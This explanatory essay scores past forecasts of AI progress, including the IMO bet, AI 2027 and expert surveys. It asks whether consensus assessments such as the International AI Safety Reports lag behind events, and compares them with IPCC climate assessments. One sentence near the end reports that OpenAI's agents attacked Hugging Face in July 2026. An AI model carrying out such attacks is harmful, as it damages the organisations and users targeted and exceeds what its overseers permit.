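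### The olympiad forecasts and a Brier score

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. They looked for a prediction on which they differed, and chose whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives Christiano's probability as no more than 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. A play-money market stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. After the 2025 olympiad, the market paid out for "yes" and Christiano accepted the result.

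Because these people gave probabilities, it is possible to score them. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the superforecasters' 2.3%, the score is

(1 − 0.023)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.95

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold | Brier score |
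|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Play-money market, after the trade | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than everyone in the table. But a single event is a poor test, so this doesn't show that 50% was a sensible forecast in 2022. Among many unrelated events given a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 should happen.

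The superforecasters and the experts also have similar Brier scores, although the experts thought gold nearly four times as likely. Christiano preferred to compare the probabilities directly. Yudkowsky's probability of gold was twice as high as his, so Yudkowsky gained one "bit" of credit (log₂ 2 = 1). If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of "transformative" AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

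The International AI Safety Reports can't be given a Brier score, because that requires a probability and an event that clearly does or does not happen by some date. The interim report said that AI could not develop entirely novel complex ideas, but this described AI in May 2024 and came with no probability or date by which it might change. One reader might take it to mean a 10% chance of such ideas by the end of 2026, which would score 0.81 if they appeared. Another might think it implied nothing about 2026 and put the chance at 50%, which would score 0.25, so the difference would come entirely from the readers. The reports' statements about the future are no easier to score, because they allowed for any pace of progress, and even the forecast of training compute had no probability.

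Even precise questions can go unscored. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* drew 143 forecasters, but the site annulled the part about FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI had replaced the problem set in June 2026, which may be why.

### A later panel of experts

The numerical forecasts most similar to the reports come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a large group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI appears to have done so within a year, unless the question requires the Clay Institute to award its prize.

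A forecast of 60% by 2040 is not wrong just because the event came early. But if the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean only about 6% a year, and most of the panel probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones. Wide disagreement between the experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest, so a median hides some people who expected much faster progress.

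The panel also underestimated progress in programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro* is a set of programming contest problems, and at its launch the best model solved none of the hard ones without outside tools. The median expert predicted that the top score on those hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from later results, including one by GPT-5.2, that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

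### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, a few months at a time, how AI might automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence before the end of 2027. The scenario includes many numerical predictions so that the project could check it later. The project scores each one by comparing actual progress towards the predicted value with the pace the scenario predicted. A score of 100% means that the two are equal.

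*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, something the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was two months at most. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including one that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

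The project's new estimate in August was 70% to 90%, and the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used 75% as a single figure. The change between the two gradings does not necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the second left out some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The project named several misses: the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, American companies' security was weaker than in the scenario, and the public was less interested in AI.

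In the scenario's central version, AI at the end of 2026 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about three working weeks (120 hours). METR's figure in May was about three hours. To match the scenario, the time horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75% or 84%. But they chose the method that gave the lower figure and published the data behind it.

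In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors accepted a less probable story in exchange for a detailed one, so it would also be unfair to treat every detail of *AI 2027* as what they thought most likely. The scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but Lifland himself expected a superhuman programmer around 2030, three years later than in the scenario. The pace of 65% to 75% is therefore a worse result for the scenario than for Lifland's own forecast.

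Kokotajlo had erred in the other direction before. In a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the forecast highly. The post's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly a neutral judge.

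Metaculus is a weaker example of overestimation. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 as the expected date of "weakly general AI", later than its users had expected in 2025. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test and an old video game, so progress elsewhere may not bring the date forward. A forecast date also tends to move later while the event hasn't happened. If people think an event is equally likely in every future year, their median date stays the same number of years away, so it moves a year later each year even if nobody changes their mind. The later date therefore shows that users changed their views at most modestly, and the question is still open.

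Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects bolder claims by individuals, and most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own figure, AI wrote a little over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, well after his deadline. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026.

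Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make memorable predictions about next year. Her collection shows that bold forecasts often fail, but it is weak evidence of what the average forecaster believed.

### Sceptics who named a date

Gary Marcus was one of the few sceptics who put dates on their predictions. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of tasks by the end of that year. The tasks came from a bet about AI in 2027 that he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Taylor judged Marcus correct, since AI could perhaps do the reading-comprehension task but not four others. Marcus's prediction was cautious, because a single system would have had to solve at least five tasks to refute it.

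Marcus also predicted that in 2026 humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". "All demo" looks too strong, since 1X was taking orders for a home robot in 2025, but the robot's reliance on remote operators supports his broader point. He did not specify how much product would count as "very little", so the prediction is hard to test, as are many of the reports' judgements.

Taylor's own sceptical prediction failed. In 2023 she chose a puzzle about repeated words and predicted that, even if AI learned to solve it by 2025, it would still fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy. She later marked this prediction as false and said she had underestimated reasoning models. The sceptics' predictions have been more accurate about broad, practical tasks than about puzzles with a clear answer, although three predictions are very little evidence.

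### Beyond benchmarks

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for that year from 421 people. The same people forecast both test scores and effects in the world, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. The starting scores below include o3's where it had one. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

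| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
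| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good on the whole, with two results too low, one too high and two almost exact. The error on revenue was far larger, partly because the starting figure was old. The companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Even from that figure, a forecast of threefold growth would have been too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

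The respondents also put only a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating for chemical and biological risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did. *AI 2027* also overestimated the rise in public concern. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and its scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

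Forecasts about physical technology were more often too optimistic. Peter Wildeford, who placed 14th in the survey, thought it very likely that a data centre drawing a gigawatt would be fully operating before mid-2026. In September the largest on Epoch AI's list was still slightly smaller, at about 946 megawatts. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected machines to remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

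Outside benchmarks, forecasters showed no general tendency to underestimate. Their forecasts were too low on revenue and biological risk, and too high on public concern and construction. These are a handful of questions chosen by people already interested in AI, so the pattern could easily change with a longer list.

### Whether the reports did worse

The interim report's low judgements were not unusual. Paid forecasters, superforecasters and experts in the field all underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics. They gave their numbers as individuals, so the need to agree on a text cannot explain their errors. More cautious wording would not have helped the superforecasters either, because their figure of 2.3% already expressed doubt.

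Bengio's interim report estimated how fast training methods were improving more accurately than a well-known individual forecast did. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive, partly by projecting that rate. A retrospective quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's grading finds that she was nearly right about spending and hardware but assumed that methods improved by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. The interim report's range of 1.5- to 3-fold a year includes the higher rate. However, the report could draw on four more years of evidence, so the comparison favours it.

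The January 2025 edition compares less well with its contemporaries. The AI Digest's respondents answered at about the time it came out, after o3 was announced, and their median forecasts for the year were often close. Readers could have learned more from those forecasts about how capable AI would be in twelve months than from the edition, which gave no numerical forecasts for the year. But the respondents were not a typical group. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and readers in January 2025 could not have known that the group's benchmark forecasts would prove accurate.

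Success in one year also did not guarantee success in the next. Cotra, who came third in that survey, made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, her forecast of METR's time horizon was clearly too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, pushed its expected dates back during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier, and Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

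In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the groups' median forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. Many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such an algorithm. But extending the trend in MATH scores in 2021 would have missed the jump to 50% as badly as human forecasters did.

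## Whether consensus assessment lags, and why it might

Individual forecasters also underestimated AI, so the need for agreement cannot be the only reason that the reports' judgements were low. It could still have made them lower or slower to change. The argument that it did has four premises:

1. New evidence reaches a consensus report late.
2. The report's standards for sources keep out the newest results.
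3. Experts who must agree on a text settle on cautious or very wide statements.
4. The resulting errors run mostly towards underestimating AI.

If all four are true, readers should assume that AI is more capable than the latest edition suggests. This wouldn't mean that the method behind the report is biased, since any account of a fast-moving field goes out of date. A method is biased only if it leads writers to consistently overstate or understate AI's capability given the evidence they already have.

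### The o3 results

The evidence cutoff for the January 2025 edition was 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, too late for the main text. Bengio added a two-page chair's note about them just before the key findings.

Bengio wrote that o3 did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and beat many human experts on some of them. On one abstract reasoning test, it achieved a result that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that researchers needed to find out how much AI was speeding up its own development. He asked readers to remember, when reading the edition's risk assessments, that AI had improved since the experts wrote them.

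The note also cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well o3 handled open-ended work, and that there was no evidence to confirm or rule out major new risks. That caution was sensible, since Epoch AI later measured a much lower FrontierMath score for the public version of o3 than OpenAI had reported for the early one.

The o3 results came too late for the production schedule, and they were also surprising. The surprise is more relevant to bias, because experts who expected such a result could have said so before 5 December. But Bengio said he was surprised too, so he would probably not have predicted the result even if he had written the whole edition alone. Forecasters who worked outside any committee made similar mistakes.

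The note also shows that one person could respond within weeks when 96 contributors could not. The main text did not change, so readers who went straight to the capabilities chapter would have found the older assessment.

### How much a delay matters

The January 2025 edition came out on 29 January, 55 days after its writing cut-off. If AI's time horizon doubles every T days, then over a delay of d days it grows by a factor of

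2^(d/T)

The table applies this to three doubling times. The slowest, 207 days, is close to METR's average since 2019. The fastest, 89 days, is METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024. The third, 122 days, is about four months, which is around where most other recent estimates fall.

| Delay | Doubling every 207 days | Every 122 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days (cut-off to publication) | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
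| One year | 3.4x | 8x | 17x |
| 425 days (cut-off to the 2026 edition) | 4.2x | 11x | 27x |

The wait before publication made little difference. Even at the fastest rate, the horizon grew only 1.5-fold in that time, about the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three months apart. It grew far more while people were relying on the published edition, whose evidence was 425 days old when the 2026 edition replaced it.

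A single author who published once a year would have had nearly the same problem. Consensus does add some delay, because each round of comments takes time. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft. But for the January 2025 edition, removing the wait between cut-off and publication would have saved 55 of the 425 days, about an eighth.

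These figures apply only to the kind of software tasks METR uses. They also assume smooth growth, whereas o3's result on ARC-AGI was a sudden jump. Even a short delay can matter a great deal if a jump like that happens during it.

Some evidence is already old when the writers receive it. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, for example, tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. Researchers need time to recruit people, run the experiment and write it up, and this delay would affect a report with a single author too.

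### What the source standards keep out

Bengio's interim report lists six criteria for sources, including influence in the scientific community. A new paper can meet the other five on the day it appears, but it cannot yet be influential because nobody has had time to build on it. Applying the criteria strictly would therefore favour older results, which usually describe weaker AI.

The writers do not seem to have applied it strictly. Ten of the first twelve entries in the interim report's reference list carry the asterisk for company work, and several are product pages, such as Meta's announcement of Llama 3. Most of these entries only identify a model mentioned in the text, so they reveal little about how the writers weighed evidence. But they show that the writers were willing to cite recent company material.

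Bengio's decision to take no input from companies restricted the report more, because companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI. His writers could cite what a developer had published, but they could not ask the developer what its next model would do. Developers often know this months before anyone else.

Asking OpenAI about o3 probably would not have helped. Companies could comment on the January 2025 edition, but OpenAI was not among the reviewers. Even if it had been, it would have had little reason to reveal an unannounced product in a process that included its competitors Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

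Looser standards would have made the report more current, but they would also have let in more false claims, such as the OpenAI executive's mistaken announcement about the Erdős problems.

### How agreement shapes a statement

The reports' lists of what AI can and cannot do rest on what "most experts agree", so an ability stays on the "cannot" list until enough experts have changed their minds. Suppose a new result persuades all the experts at an even rate over a year. The ability would leave the "cannot" list after six months if staying there requires a bare majority, and would join the "can" list after almost ten months if that requires 80% agreement.

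This may have happened to novel ideas, which the January 2025 edition dropped from the "cannot" list without adding them to the "can" list. Under a majority rule, the lists change later than the quickest experts would change them, but before the slowest would. They are late only if the median expert is late, in which case most experts writing alone would be late too. Requiring more than a majority adds delay beyond the experts' own.

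The need for agreement might also make the wording more cautious. The interim report's page of "differing views" contains only Ciarán Seoighe's objections. He worried that the negative tone would make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would then have less influence on policymakers. The only recorded pressure on the tone was therefore to make it less negative.

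That is weak evidence of bias in the judgements on capability, because Seoighe objected to the tone and did not dispute any statement about what AI could do. The panel also had no veto over the writers. But the page leaves out any objections that the writers accepted, so readers cannot tell from it how much the panel's comments changed the text.

Because the experts disagreed about future progress, the report's statement on it was very broad. Bengio wrote in the interim report that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The January 2025 edition kept a similar range. Everyone can sign such a statement because it excludes almost nothing. For the same reason, it cannot underestimate AI progress, but it is a poor guide to what will happen.

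### Which way the errors run

Nearly all the judgements that later results overtook had underestimated AI. The form of the statements is enough to explain this without assuming bias. A statement that AI cannot do something becomes false when AI improves, but AI as a whole rarely loses an ability it already has. Even a list that was perfectly accurate in May 2024 would therefore by now contain only errors that underestimate AI.

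For a numerical judgement, it is possible to separate bias from ageing. Let s be the time horizon that a report states, c the true horizon at the writing cut-off and n the horizon now. The error in doublings is then

log₂(n/s) = log₂(c/s) + log₂(n/c)

The first term on the right is the error the writers made, and the second is the growth after they stopped writing. The half-hour figure in the 2026 edition came directly from METR's measurements, so the first term was close to zero, and almost all of the figure's sixfold error by May 2026 came from later growth.

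A fairer test of bias is how the writers chose among evidence they already had. None of the judgements scored here was wrong when written, but three choices leaned towards understating AI capability. The interim report's summary and capabilities chapter left out the falling price of AI. The same report stated that AI for biological uses presented no clear current threat, a stronger claim than the few available studies could support. The 2026 edition extrapolated from METR's longer doubling time, although METR had already published a shorter one.

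At least one choice was probably too high, the January 2025 edition's estimate of 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026. If low and high choices were equally likely, at least three out of four would be low about 31% of the time. Someone else might also pick different examples. The record is compatible with a mild bias towards low estimates but does not establish one.

### The comparison with climate science

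The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has published consensus assessments since 1990, long enough for researchers to check its projections. In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They meant that scientists require more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

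Much of their evidence concerns sea level and ice. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than any model in the IPCC's 2007 assessment projected. But the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, erred in the other direction, projecting more warming than occurred.

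The closest parallel to the AI reports is the IPCC's 2007 assessment of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Before the assessment, scientists saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted. New ways to estimate the effect on sea level were emerging, but the papers had either not passed peer review or missed the deadline. The IPCC's writers had access to some of the findings, but they projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 without including any future acceleration in ice flow. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

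Late evidence, strict standards and the need for agreement seem to have lowered that projection. Several of the writers said in interviews that it was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be right, but find it equally plausible that the writers were too cautious. They add that it is too early to know whether the projection was too low.

They also describe why scientists might fear a false alarm more than a missed danger. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm and no hole formed. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

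The same habit appears in debates with no obvious political stakes. Some geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, partly because the idea seemed too dramatic. If scientists in general have this habit, AI researchers may have it too.

The record for global temperature is different. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, a 2020 paper by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, including those from the IPCC's first three assessments. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

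Some of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about emissions. A 1988 scenario by James Hansen, for example, overestimated warming by about 54%, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. When Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each projection implied for a given change in greenhouse gases and other human influences, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The researchers found no systematic error in either direction.

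The two studies are compatible, because Brysse and colleagues also found that recent temperature projections had been about right. Scientists understood the physics of warming well but the flow of ice much less well, and they left out what they could not calculate. AI capability is more like ice flow, since scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors fall but not when the model will be able to prove a theorem or break into a network.

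The comparison with climate assessment also fails because AI capability changes much faster than the climate. The world has been warming by about 0.19°C per decade, so year-old evidence misses about 0.02°C of warming. AI's time horizon may grow between 3-fold and 17-fold in a year. A list of things AI cannot do may therefore need changing within months, whereas a climate assessment can remain useful for years.

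The IPCC also published projections that researchers could test against both emissions and temperature, so the climate study could separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the climate science. Nobody can do the same for the AI reports, because they forecast training compute but did not say which abilities a given amount of compute would bring.

The two fields also face different outside pressures. In Brysse and colleagues' account, critics mainly accused climate scientists of being alarmist. AI developers can profit from exaggerating what their products do, so a low estimate of AI capability may reflect healthy distrust of advertising. A dramatic result in AI can also be good news, such as finding a software flaw in time to fix it. The climate research offers a plausible reason why the AI reports might underestimate capability, but it is not evidence that they did.

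### When a wide range is the right answer

The best defence of the interim report and the January 2025 edition is that they were meant to describe what AI could do at the time, so it would be unfair to fault their lists of abilities for not predicting later models.

But governments asked for the reports to help them make decisions, and a decision made in January may still be in force two years later. Calling the text a snapshot warns policymakers that it will age, but not that a sentence about coding may be out of date by the summer while one about household robots may last for years.

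A wide range for future progress may also be right, because experts disagreed and a chair who picked one pace would have hidden that. Several people who made narrower forecasts were badly wrong.

A forecast can still be wide and informative. Suppose one group says only that slow, steady and rapid progress are all possible, while another gives them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Both allow for every outcome, but the second forecast helps a government decide how much to spend preparing for rapid progress, and others can score its accuracy later. The probabilities may seem more precise than they are, especially if the experts disagree widely, but the group could also publish the spread of their answers.

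In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They give no probabilities, but they explain that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and that AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. Readers can watch for these developments between editions.

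### Ways to keep an assessment current

The chair's note was the most current remedy the series has tried. It discusses DeepSeek's R1, which came out in the same month as the edition. One person can write such a note quickly and with little effort, but it carries only that person's authority. It also works only for news that arrives before publication, so it could not have covered o3 if OpenAI had announced the model in February 2025.

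The Key Updates were meant to cover developments between editions. The first, on capabilities, appeared 314 days after the January 2025 edition's cut-off. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown about 6-fold by then and 11-fold by the 2026 edition. A single update therefore roughly halved how far the text fell behind at its worst. With updates every three months, the horizon would grow about 1.7-fold between them.

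The series has fallen well short of that schedule. The second Key Update covered safeguards, and by October 2026 no capability update appears to have followed the 2026 edition, whose evidence was then at least ten months old.

The 2026 edition's evidence was about two months old on publication, and METR had superseded one of its figures five days earlier. Its forecasts and scenarios did not make it more current, but a scenario can stay useful after test scores change because it describes what faster or slower progress might lead to. Outsiders can also score the forecasts against what happens, although the expert panel behind them has underestimated progress too.

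A newer body could fill some of the gaps between editions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five months after the 2026 edition. The panel's launch page doesn't give a cut-off date for the writing, so the publication date is the only guide to how current the report was. Later that month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was the clearest evidence so far that AI could carry out sophisticated cyber attacks on its own.

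The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, and it plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues before then. The briefs could be a better remedy for the lag than the annual report if the panel can publish them within weeks, but a brief that needs many rounds of agreement could be as late as a full report.

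A simpler remedy would be to print an expected expiry date beside each statement that AI cannot do something. If the statement concerns tasks of length L, the current time horizon is h and the doubling time is T, the statement should last for about

T × log₂(L/h)

The 2026 edition put the best 50% horizon at just over two hours and repeated that AI could not carry out multi-day projects alone. A horizon of two working days, or 16 hours, is about three doublings longer. The statement about multi-day projects would therefore hold for about 20 months at the slowest doubling rate in the table, 12 months at the middle rate and 9 months at the fastest.

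An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's tasks in March 2026, about four months after the cut-off and five months sooner than even the shortest estimate would have predicted. But a reader who knew that the statement might be out of date before the end of 2026 would have had a reason to look for newer evidence.
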